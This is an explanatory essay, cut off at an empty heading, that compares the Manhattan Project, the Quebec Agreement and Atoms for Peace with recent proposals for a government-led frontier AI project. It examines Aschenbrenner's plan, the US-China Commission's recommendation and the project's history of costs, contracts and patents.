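# The Manhattan Project, the Quebec Agreement and Atoms for Peace as precedents for AI development

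## What is being compared with AI, and by whom?

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's programme of 1942 to 1946 to build atomic bombs, with British and Canadian participation. The Quebec Agreement was the secret pact of August 1943 under which the United States and Britain worked on the bomb together. Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, was the American policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries under conditions. Since 2024, several people who expect or want governments to take charge of advanced artificial intelligence have cited one or more of these as a model. They look to the Manhattan Project for how to organise the work, to the Quebec Agreement for how to bring in allies, and to Atoms for Peace for what to offer everyone else.

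### Fission, and the problem of material

In December 1938, the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. The uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces, which together weighed less than the original nucleus because some of its mass had turned into energy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated the energy released, which was so large that it had to come from a new kind of process. Frisch named it fission, after the biologists' word for cell division, as the Energy Department's historian Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*.

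When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, usually two, which can split other uranium nuclei and release more neutrons. This chain reaction can produce steady heat for a power station if it is controlled, or an enormous explosion if it is not. Because civilian and military nuclear technology start from the same physics and need some of the same materials, anyone planning to share civilian technology has to worry about its military use.

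The idea of fission was widely known, but material that would sustain the right kind of reaction was scarce. Niels Bohr brought news of fission to the United States in January 1939, and French, British, German, Soviet and Japanese scientists all did some work on it during the war. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238. By March 1940, physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 is the form that slow neutrons readily split. Gosling notes that it makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium. Ordinary chemical processes cannot separate the two forms because they behave identically in chemical reactions, but uranium-235 is slightly lighter, with three fewer neutrons. Enrichment uses this small difference in weight to raise the share of uranium-235, usually by repeating the process many times in very large plants.

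The second way was to use plutonium, an element that Glenn Seaborg's group discovered in February 1941. Plutonium also undergoes fission, and a nuclear reactor can make it from the plentiful uranium-238. Because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. But this route requires building a reactor and then a plant to process the intensely radioactive material it produces. The K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States paid for both routes at once.

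A government that understood the physics still needed plants to produce uranium-235 or plutonium before it could have a bomb, and the Energy Department chronology in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* shows how slow this was. Construction of Y-12, one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, began in February 1943. A year later Y-12 sent the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos 200 grams of uranium-235. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, chose Hanford in Washington State for the plutonium reactors in January 1943. Between then and February 1945, when Los Alamos received its first plutonium, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that a bomb might need three times as much material as he had thought nine months before. The first test came less than six months after the plutonium arrived.

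### The dates

The table runs from the discovery of fission to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work. Most of the dates up to 1947 come from the same chronology. The dates for the Hyde Park understanding and the end of the Quebec Agreement come from a memorandum by Arneson, a State Department official, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

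| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in uranium |
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Roosevelt about the possibility of very powerful bombs; Roosevelt discusses the letter with an adviser on 11 October |
| 21 October 1939 | Roosevelt's new Uranium Committee meets for the first time |
| 24 February 1941 | Seaborg's group discovers plutonium |
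| 28 June 1941 | Vannevar Bush becomes head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which contracts war research to universities and firms |
| 2 July 1941 | The MAUD report, by a British committee, concludes that a bomb is feasible |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of the bomb |
| 13 August 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
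| 19 August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement |
| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill agree at Hyde Park that collaboration should continue after the war |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test the first bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control of atomic research |
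| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act |
| 1 January 1947 | The civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the Army |
| 7 January 1948 | A new understanding, the *modus vivendi*, replaces the Quebec Agreement |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| December 1953 | Eisenhower announces Atoms for Peace |
| 1957 | The IAEA comes into being |

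Official sources do not agree on every date. The National Park Service dates the Manhattan Project from 18 June 1942, about eight weeks earlier than the chronology does, to August 1947, when the Army wound up the last of the organisation. These differences do not affect the comparison with AI, for which the order of events matters more. The wartime project and the Quebec Agreement overlapped, but both ended before Atoms for Peace began, so no government has ever run all three together. The United States had also lost its nuclear monopoly four years before Atoms for Peace began.

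The Quebec Agreement was between two countries, the United States and Britain. People sometimes describe it as a pact among three, a more consequential mistake but an easy one to make, because Canada hosted the conference and took part in the work. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) has only Roosevelt's and Churchill's names at the foot, and the British treaty register, in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States*, lists the treaty as bilateral. Canada got one of six seats on the Combined Policy Committee, which the two governments set up in Washington to oversee the joint work.

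Churchill arranged that seat by letter. On 11 August 1943, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge, he wrote to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, proposing a Canadian member because of Canada's role in the project. In his next letter held there, dated 19 August, he enclosed a copy of the articles, already signed, and told King that Roosevelt had accepted King's minister C. D. Howe for the committee. Anyone who cites Quebec as a precedent for a coalition is therefore citing an agreement that two governments signed and a third, Canada, had a voice in carrying out.

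### What the AI terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Building them takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which developers train and run their systems. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also guard algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. A spy at Oak Ridge could steal knowledge but not the plant or any useful amount of its enriched uranium, whereas model weights are a file that a spy could copy.

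Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. Writers draw the line between the two in different places, so it helps to check which one an argument depends on. By late 2026 the leading systems could write and test software, solve some research-level problems in mathematics and work for hours on a well-defined task without help. They were less reliable at open-ended research. Specialists disagreed over whether any of them counted as AGI, and superintelligence was still a forecast.

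### Aschenbrenner's proposal

Scholars have reviewed the nuclear analogy at some length, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has written the fullest version of it as a plan. In June 2024 he self-published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay (Fortune, 2025). Its fourth chapter, *The Project*, contains all three precedents.

The comparison centres on a single AI project under government direction. Aschenbrenner says this could mean nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll, but he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This might be a joint venture among the cloud companies, the AI developers and the government, which the developers would join more or less voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.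 In a footnote, he calls this arrangement "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. He also wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. He writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about that project, and he would prefer the Senate to confirm the new project's key officials.

He proposes two circles of countries around the project. The inner one, which "might look like the Quebec Agreement", would be a tight alliance of democracies that builds superintelligence together. He would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and other core allies, including NATO members, for their industry. The 1943 agreement involved only two governments. The outer circle would get an offer along the lines of Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the later agreement meant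 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and its partners would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments on deploying AI, and accept limits on uses that could also serve military ends.

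Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He is predicting a government project, whether or not anyone likes it. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026, the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. Superintelligence would follow by 2030. His reasoning is partly historical. Officials ignored the possibility of an atomic bomb until most of the relevant scientists believed it was possible, and then moved very fast. He saw the same pattern in the American response to Covid in March 2020, and he thinks it would recur after frightening demonstrations of AI or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories.

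He argues separately that the government *should* step in. He thinks no private company can protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets against a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and at one point he says that security alone would justify the project. He does not want chief executives to hold what he regards as military power, and prefers the courts, laws and chains of command that already restrain the armed forces. He worries that competing firms would race through the dangerous period when they ought to slow down. He also believes that only a government could defend the data centres, assemble allies and enforce a regime against the spread of superintelligence. He concedes that governments have poor incentives, and he is "not confident that a government project would be competent".

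Either of these arguments could be right without the other. Washington might take over frontier AI out of fear and run it badly, in which case the forecast would be right and the advice at best unhelpful. Or the advice might be sound even if no government follows it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as someone who "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, which seems the fairer reading, since much of the chapter is advocacy. In places his case for the project also relies on the forecast. He argues that if the project is coming anyway, it had better come early, while there is still time to tighten security and prepare officials. A reader who doubts that it is coming has no reason to accept that part of the argument.

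The forecast is also vague. "Some form of government AGI project" could mean anything from seizure of the companies to a large set of defence contracts, and the more loosely the phrase is read, the less we would learn from the forecast coming true. It was still unresolved in October 2026, when the earliest of its dates had only just arrived.

### The Commission and the Energy Secretary

Five months after the essay, the phrase appeared in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The report is dated 19 November, and its first recommendation is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. For this program, it recommends that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multiyear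 contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that the secretary of defense give items that AI developers need a "DX" rating, the highest priority grade for defence orders, which puts those orders ahead of a supplier's other business.

All twelve commissioners voted for the report, which gives the recommendation some weight, although they were voting on the whole document and its 32 recommendations. Congress is not required to act on any of them. The commissioners borrowed mainly the Manhattan Project's funding, urgency and priority for scarce supplies. They did not propose a leader like Groves, a secret site or a merger of laboratories, and neither of their two steps deals with allies or with benefits for the rest of the world. Their goal is also unclear. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then add that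 such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part matches the usual meaning of AGI, while the second is close to superintelligence. A programme could achieve the first without the second, and Aschenbrenner's argument about military power depends on the second.

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, used the comparison even more loosely. On 25 February 2025 he told reporters in Albuquerque that "a second Manhattan Project" was coming, by which he meant "the very fast moving pace of AI" (Grover 2025). Three days later he was at Oak Ridge, where the wartime uranium plants had stood. The public radio station WPLN reported him as saying, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," and adding that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first. The Department of Energy's official statement, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak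 Ridge National Lab* (2025), gives the phrase as "a new Manhattan Project".

Wright made the remark with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, at his side. The two had come to see what the organisers called an "AI Jam Session". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes more than a thousand scientists from nine national laboratories spending the day trying out commercial AI models on their own research problems. Wright also talked about using nuclear power to supply AI with electricity. In 1943 the firms at Oak Ridge were building plants to a government order, for a product that only the government would own, whereas in February 2025 the government's scientists were customers testing systems that private companies had designed, paid for and controlled. Wright's department later started its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission,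 but that week he was praising a race among companies, which he wanted the government to help with energy and laboratories.

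## How did a small committee become the Manhattan Project?

The project Wright and the Commission had in mind, with factories and a general in charge, existed for only about half the time between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2022) divides those six and a half years into half a year with no serious government action, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. By his count, the US government spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

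### The Uranium Committee

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped Einstein draft his August 1939 letter to Roosevelt. More than two months passed before Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, could present it in person. According to Gosling, Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt then assigned the matter to a committee of civilians and military officers under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

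Briggs's committee asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and in February 1940 the government released $6,000, its first spending on uranium. The money went to Columbia University, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi hoped to start a chain reaction in a "pile", the early name for a reactor. Private foundations paid for most of the other American work. This caution was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, and the Americans were still thinking about slow neutrons, which can run a power station but cannot make a useful bomb.

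In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush asked Roosevelt for a National Defense Research Committee to organise military science, and Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes. The new body absorbed the Uranium Committee. Bush removed the Uranium Committee's military members, barred foreign-born scientists from sitting on it and stopped the publication of articles on uranium, but he did little to speed up its work. Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading American laboratory for nuclear physics at Berkeley, began to complain that Briggs was too slow, and Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its panels reported in May and July, but neither gave Bush the evidence he wanted that uranium would matter in a war the United States might soon join. The May panel correctly predicted that no bomb would be ready before 1945.

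By then Bush headed the new research agency, OSRD, which gave him direct access to the president. The uranium work became a section of OSRD under the code name S-1.

### The British report

Scientists in Britain had meanwhile got further with the theory. Two refugee physicists, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, had worked out that a uranium-235 bomb would need fast neutrons and could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. The MAUD Committee built on their work, and in a draft report in July 1941 it estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

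According to Ord, the report nearly had no effect, because Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He discovered what Briggs had done and went to Lawrence, who took up the case in Washington. Gosling gives more credit to Bush and to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who now ran the research committee under Bush. They had a draft from their own London office within days of the academy's July report and, in Gosling's account, went to work on it immediately. Both accounts can be true, since Briggs's copy was not the only one, and Oliphant may have won over the physicists while Bush was already trying to persuade the president. In either case, the Americans were acting on British calculations, and Churchill's government would later have good reason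 to feel it had earned a share in the result.

Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to talk to the Army about construction, but not to start production without permission. A third academy report, a month before Pearl Harbor, put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50 million to $100 million. On 18 December, with the country at war, Conant told the S-1 scientists that the policy was now an all-out effort. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account the government published in August 1945, records Conant's view that only the military value of a bomb could justify this effort. Roosevelt approved Bush's report in January and returned it, advising Bush to keep it in his own safe.

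Gosling thinks no single decision created the project. Each step committed the government to a little more and made the next one easier. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, describes a sudden awakening. Officials moved very fast once they were convinced, but convincing them took a war, an ally's research and two years of lobbying.

### The Army and Groves

OSRD could fund research but could not build factories, so in the summer of 1942 Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over engineering, procurement and site selection, with $54 million of the budget proposed for 1943. OSRD kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

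The handover to the Army began badly. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, knew no nuclear physics and moved cautiously. He put off buying a good site in Tennessee despite pressure from the scientists, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between them and the Army. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, over Marshall. Within two days Groves had moved to buy the site and obtained a higher priority for the project's materials.

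Roosevelt headed the new chain of command. Below him, a Top Policy Group settled the broad questions. Its members were Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. A smaller Military Policy Committee supervised the work, including plans for using the bomb. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and Rear Admiral Purnell and Major General Styer represented the Navy and the Army. Groves ran the project under this committee, with Colonel Kenneth Nichols as his chief aide. He controlled the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where companies built and ran the plants, and at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer directed the scientists.

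A question from Los Alamos could thus reach the president through Groves and two small groups, both of which included Bush and Conant, so very few people had to agree on a decision. Vice President Wallace, who was on the list, had known about the project since July 1941. Aschenbrenner's remark that even the vice president did not know about it is therefore wrong about Wallace, though it fits his successor, Harry Truman, who took office in January 1945.

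### Paying for several routes at once

In May 1942 the leaders of S-1 were considering four ways of making bomb material and could not tell which was best. Three of them enriched uranium. Lawrence's electromagnetic method sent charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. Gaseous diffusion pushed a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. A centrifuge spun the gas so that the heavier molecules moved outwards. The fourth method made plutonium in a pile. All four had serious problems. In 1940, for example, a single electromagnetic laboratory machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. The S-1 leaders recommended developing all four for production regardless of cost.

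In November, Groves forced a decision. The Military Policy Committee cancelled the centrifuge, because parts of Westinghouse's model kept failing from vibration, and moved the other three methods directly to full-scale plants. Groves then asked Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to carry out a last review with three men from the chemical company DuPont. The reviewers ranked diffusion first and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant, because they doubted that Lawrence's machines could produce enough. They compromised after Conant objected that a diffusion plant would yield no enriched uranium until all of it was running, whereas the electromagnetic method might produce enough for a bomb in 1944.

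The *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush sent to Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall on 15 December, gives the reasoning. In June the planners had hoped to narrow the methods to one, or at most two, within six months. They still had three, and Bush wrote that it did not seem safe to go further. His caution made sense because the methods were likely to fail for unrelated reasons. Nobody had yet made a reliable barrier for diffusion, and the first chain reaction had taken place less than two weeks earlier. If each method had perhaps an even chance of working in time, the chance that at least one of the three would do so was much better, and the president had told Bush in March that time was "very much of the essence".

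Bush estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, but called the figure approximate because so much was unknown. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. The table compares Bush's estimates for the main plants with what the government had spent by the end of 1945, using figures from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). All amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

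| Part of the project | Estimate to build, December 1942 | Actual plant cost | Plant and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, gaseous diffusion (Oak Ridge) | 150 | 458 | 512 |
| Y-12, electromagnetic (Oak Ridge) | 10 | 301 | 478 |
| S-50, thermal diffusion (Oak Ridge) | none planned | 11 | 16 |
| Other Oak Ridge facilities | – | 113 | 183 |
| Hanford, plutonium | 100 | 340 | 390 |
| Heavy-water plants | 20 | 16 | 27 |
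| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | – | 21 | 103 |
| Los Alamos | – | 37 | 74 |
| Other research and development | – | 63 | 70 |
| Government overhead | – | 23 | 37 |
| Total | about 400, including operation | 1,382 | 1,890 |

K-25 and Hanford each cost about three times the estimate to build. Y-12 cost thirty times Bush's estimate of $10 million, but that estimate was for a small plant that he already expected to enlarge. Oak Ridge took 63 per cent of the money, while Los Alamos, which dominates most popular accounts, took 4 per cent. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress much the same in 1945, when he deplored scientists' habit of pretending that they had done the job with their own hands.

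Ord calculates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The planners backed several methods of enriching uranium but dropped the centrifuge, which turned out to be the best. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with fairly minor changes that used existing engineering, and it became about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime designers had settled on one basic layout too early and then only adjusted its details. Backing several methods protected Groves's planners against the failure of any one, but they still had to choose which to back in 1942, based on the little they knew then.

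The project's leaders eventually stopped treating the enrichment methods at Oak Ridge as rivals. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had continued with thermal diffusion, which separates uranium in tall pipes that are hot on one side and cold on the other. The Uranium Committee had dismissed the idea in 1940, and it could never have produced weapons material alone. Late in the war, as Ord explains, the leaders realised that each process was most efficient at a different level of enrichment, so they could run the processes in series, with each plant feeding the next. S-50, the thermal diffusion plant, did the first and easiest part of the work, K-25 took the uranium further, and Y-12, which performed well even at high purity, finished it. S-50 cost less than 1 per cent of the total and improved the output of plants on which the government had already spent almost a billion dollars.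 Groves could make this improvement only because he had more than one method available.

### Los Alamos changes course

The project nearly had no bomb design that could use Hanford's plutonium. Los Alamos had first planned a plutonium bomb similar to the fairly simple uranium one. But reactor plutonium contains a second form of the element, which nobody could practically remove. In 1944 the laboratory established that this second form would set off the reaction too early and ruin the explosion. By then Groves was far into building Hanford. The only way to use its plutonium was a much harder design called implosion, which some of the laboratory's staff had been studying as an alternative.

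That summer Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion, creating new divisions to work on it. The first bomb tested, in July 1945, was an implosion bomb. Ord doubts that the laboratory could have finished it in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. He also suggests, oddly but plausibly, that it helped that nobody foresaw the problem in 1942. If the planners had known, they might well have given up on plutonium, especially as DuPont already thought the odds of producing it in time were poor.

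The episode is the best evidence that the project could adapt, but it happened where changing course was easiest. Oppenheimer could move physicists from one problem to another within weeks, and his laboratory took only 4% of the budget. Groves could not have repurposed a half-built reactor site that quickly. The project would also still have had the uranium bomb if implosion had failed.

### How many people, and how much of the economy?

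The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* That was about one in every 500 American workers, not counting several thousand military personnel. The contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, though he had to extrapolate from average turnover. On the Hanford building site, a fifth of the workforce left in a typical month. Those who resigned mostly cited illness, a move, another job or the working conditions, and 2 per cent complained about the wages. About two thirds of all the project's labour went into construction.

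Writers on AI have given figures for the project's share of the economy that differ by a factor of eight. In one passage Ord puts peak spending at "about a two-thousandth of GDP", or 0.05 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the project "consumed 0.4% of the U.S. GDP", but do not say over what period.

Comparing annual spending with GDP settles the question. *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, records the Manhattan Engineer District's monthly spending, which Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, copied into a comment on Wellerstein's article. Hewlett and Anderson worked from classified files, but *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, from The President and the Bomb, cautions that their work is a "first draft" and that officials could ask for changes. The GDP figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, come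 from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product*.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | US GDP ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16.1 | 166.0 | 0.01% |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 203.1 | 0.17% |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 224.4 | 0.42% |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 228.0 | 0.27% |
| 1946 | 281.0 | 227.5 | 0.12% |

The figure of 0.4 per cent of GDP is right only for 1944. Spending averaged about 0.3 per cent of GDP a year from 1943 to 1945. Over the five years it totalled $2.19 billion, a little under 1 per cent of 1944 GDP.

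Ord's smaller figure probably comes from dividing a month's spending by a year's GDP. The project's most expensive month was August 1944, when it spent $111.4 million. That is 0.0496 per cent of GDP for the whole of 1944, almost exactly one two-thousandth, but about 0.6 per cent of a single month's GDP. Ord does not show how he got the figure, so this is an inference, but later in the same work he gives the 1944 peak as 0.4 per cent, as everyone else does. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* also gives 0.4 per cent of GDP for the peak year, and 1 per cent of federal spending. A note there dates the peak to 1946, which must be a slip, since the share that year was only 0.12 per cent.

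In 2025, a project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did in 1944 would have cost about $129 billion, and one that matched the whole Manhattan Project relative to GDP would have cost about $300 billion. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, Congress would appropriate trillions, which goes well beyond the precedent he cites.

GDP is an imperfect measure of the effort, however. It exaggerates the sacrifice, because the United States was spending so much on the war that the bomb cost only about nine days' worth of war spending. It also understates the project's use of good physicists, who were scarce and were also needed for radar. Scientific work accounted for only about 8 per cent of the cost, but more money could not have produced many more physicists before the war ended.

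### What speed depended on

Groves needed steel, copper, machinery and labour that every other war programme also wanted, and he could not buy them without official priority. Bush warned in his December report that without the highest priorities nobody could predict when a bomb would be ready, and that delays might make it pointless to continue during the war. Groves had taken up the problem in his first days. According to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, a set of unsigned notes on Groves's memoir, he threatened to recommend abandoning the project unless Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, gave it an AAA rating. Nelson gave way. Ord calls the rating AA-1, so the grade is uncertain, but both sources date it to September 1942. The DX rating that the Commission wants for AI developers' supplies would serve the same purpose.

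The project's spending also received little scrutiny. The first $85 million came out of construction funds that the Army's Chief of Engineers controlled, and Bush asked Roosevelt to let him sign contracts for more money than he had. The Congressional Research Service, citing Groves's memoir, reports that when members of Congress inquired, the secretary of war discouraged them from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque, although Congress as a whole still did not know about the project. By then the Engineer District had spent about $430 million. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Secrecy helped the schedule, but it also meant that almost nobody outside the project could ask whether the third or fourth plant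 was worth building.

Groves accepted a lot of waste to save time. On 1 December 1942 he told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, a day before Fermi's pile in Chicago showed that a chain reaction was possible. His engineers settled the designs of whole plants before the research was finished, knowing that later results would force changes. They also skipped the pilot plants in which manufacturers normally find their mistakes, and Gosling writes that the real plants suffered intermittent shutdowns and "endless troubleshooting" once they started up. The government spent $27 million on heavy-water plants in West Virginia, Alabama, Indiana and British Columbia in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. The graphite worked, and the project made little use of the heavy water.

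## On what terms did companies and universities work for the government?

Groves decided what to build, and companies and universities did nearly all the work of designing and running the factories under contract. Contractors employed nearly everyone on the bomb project, yet Aschenbrenner calls the AI project he imagines "unprecedentedly privatized". On the bomb project, the government owned the land, the plants, the plutonium and most of the inventions, so a company that left took little with it except experience.

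### Cost plus a fixed fee

No company could have set a sensible price for a plutonium plant in 1942, so the government usually used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. It repaid the contractor's costs and added a fee, agreed at the start, that stayed the same whatever the work ended up costing.

The Hanford plant was expected to cost $100 million and ended up costing $340 million. Suppose the government had agreed to pay a contractor the cost of such a plant plus a fixed fee of $3 million. At the final cost, the government would pay $343 million. If the plant cost only $80 million, the government would pay $83 million, and the contractor would still earn $3 million. If the fee were instead 3 per cent of the cost, it would rise to $10.2 million for a $340 million plant, and the contractor would profit from its own overspending. If the contractor had promised that plant for a fixed price of $103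 million, it would lose $237 million.

Fees could be modest. An Atomic Energy Commission contract, held by the CDC, the US public health agency, in its file on the Rocky Flats weapons plant, set a fee of $330,000 for the year from July 1952. That had to cover the contractor's head-office overheads as well as its profit. Under such contracts, the contractor gains nothing by saving money, so the government has to watch the spending itself.

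### DuPont's dollar

DuPont had long experience of explosives plants and, unusually, designed and built its own factories. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, Groves told its managers on 31 October 1942 that the outcome of the war might depend on DuPont taking on the plutonium work. They hesitated because they were short of technical staff, knew nothing about nuclear reactors, and remembered critics calling the company a "merchant of death" in the years after the First World War.

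Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, accepted the work for a fee of one dollar and refused any profit. The government would own all the patents and cover any losses or legal claims the company faced. Carpenter also made clear that DuPont did not intend to stay in atomic weapons after the war.

The government, DuPont and the University of Chicago, whose physicists had done the research, recorded their understanding in September 1943 in the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. They hoped the plant would produce about a pound of plutonium a day. Total production anywhere by then was about four millionths of a pound. DuPont promised to try, but did not guarantee any output. The parties listed ways a reactor might fail, including a fire that would spread radioactive smoke if the cooling water stopped for even a few seconds. DuPont would not accept responsibility for the results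 of its own judgement or its employees' mistakes, and the university would not guarantee that the process worked. A later review, the Department of Energy's *Authority Review Metal Fabrication Contractor Sites*, confirms that the government indemnified both.

DuPont had obtained similar protection before. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003) describes an extremely broad indemnity in DuPont's 1940 contract for an ordnance plant in West Virginia, and adds that such terms were apparently not unusual then. The clause was still in dispute in 2002, when a federal judge had to rule on whether it made the government pay for environmental clean-up (Turner, 2002, *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company, Inc. versus United States of America*). One issue was the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. Anyone who offers AI companies an open-ended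 indemnity would have to deal with the same law.

DuPont left after the war, as it had said it would. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find another operator for Hanford, and it agreed to stay only until 31 October 1946. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, pleaded with Carpenter to keep DuPont there, but Carpenter politely declined. The government had depended on a company that was free to leave, but because it owned the reactors, it could transfer them to General Electric.

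### Who owned the inventions?

OSRD had two standard patent clauses, according to the Manhattan District's official history of the project's patents (1946). Under the "long form", the contractor chose whether to apply for a patent on an invention. If it applied, it owned the patent, and the government received a licence for military and defence purposes. If it did not, the government took ownership and the contractor received a limited licence. Under the "short form", a government contracting officer decided whether to apply and who would own any patent, and the government was normally expected to own it.

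A company that invented a better pump under the long form could therefore patent it and charge competitors to use it, while the Navy used it under licence. Under the short form, the government could own the rights to the pump and decide who else could make it.

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as possible. A patent's owner can stop others from using the invention, so owning the patents would give the government a say over who entered the atomic business. OSRD's lawyers began renegotiating the older long-form contracts as short-form ones, retroactive to each contract's start date.

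The Army made concessions to companies that brought their own know-how. It took ownership of their inventions, but a firm adapting its own products could keep the sole licence for uses outside atomic energy. A firm that needed a lot of secret information from the project was entitled only to a non-exclusive licence for those uses. Firms that only supplied standard goods gave up no rights to their inventions.

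In its Hanford contract, DuPont refused all patent rights, even those the Army offered, and any duty to report inventions. Before its employees signed a patent application, it wanted a University of Chicago representative to state formally that the invention belonged to them, not to Chicago. General Electric sought more rights and won contracts that let it keep inventions of no importance to the project, though it later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts. By the end of 1946, the Army's patent staff had registered about 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications.

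### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

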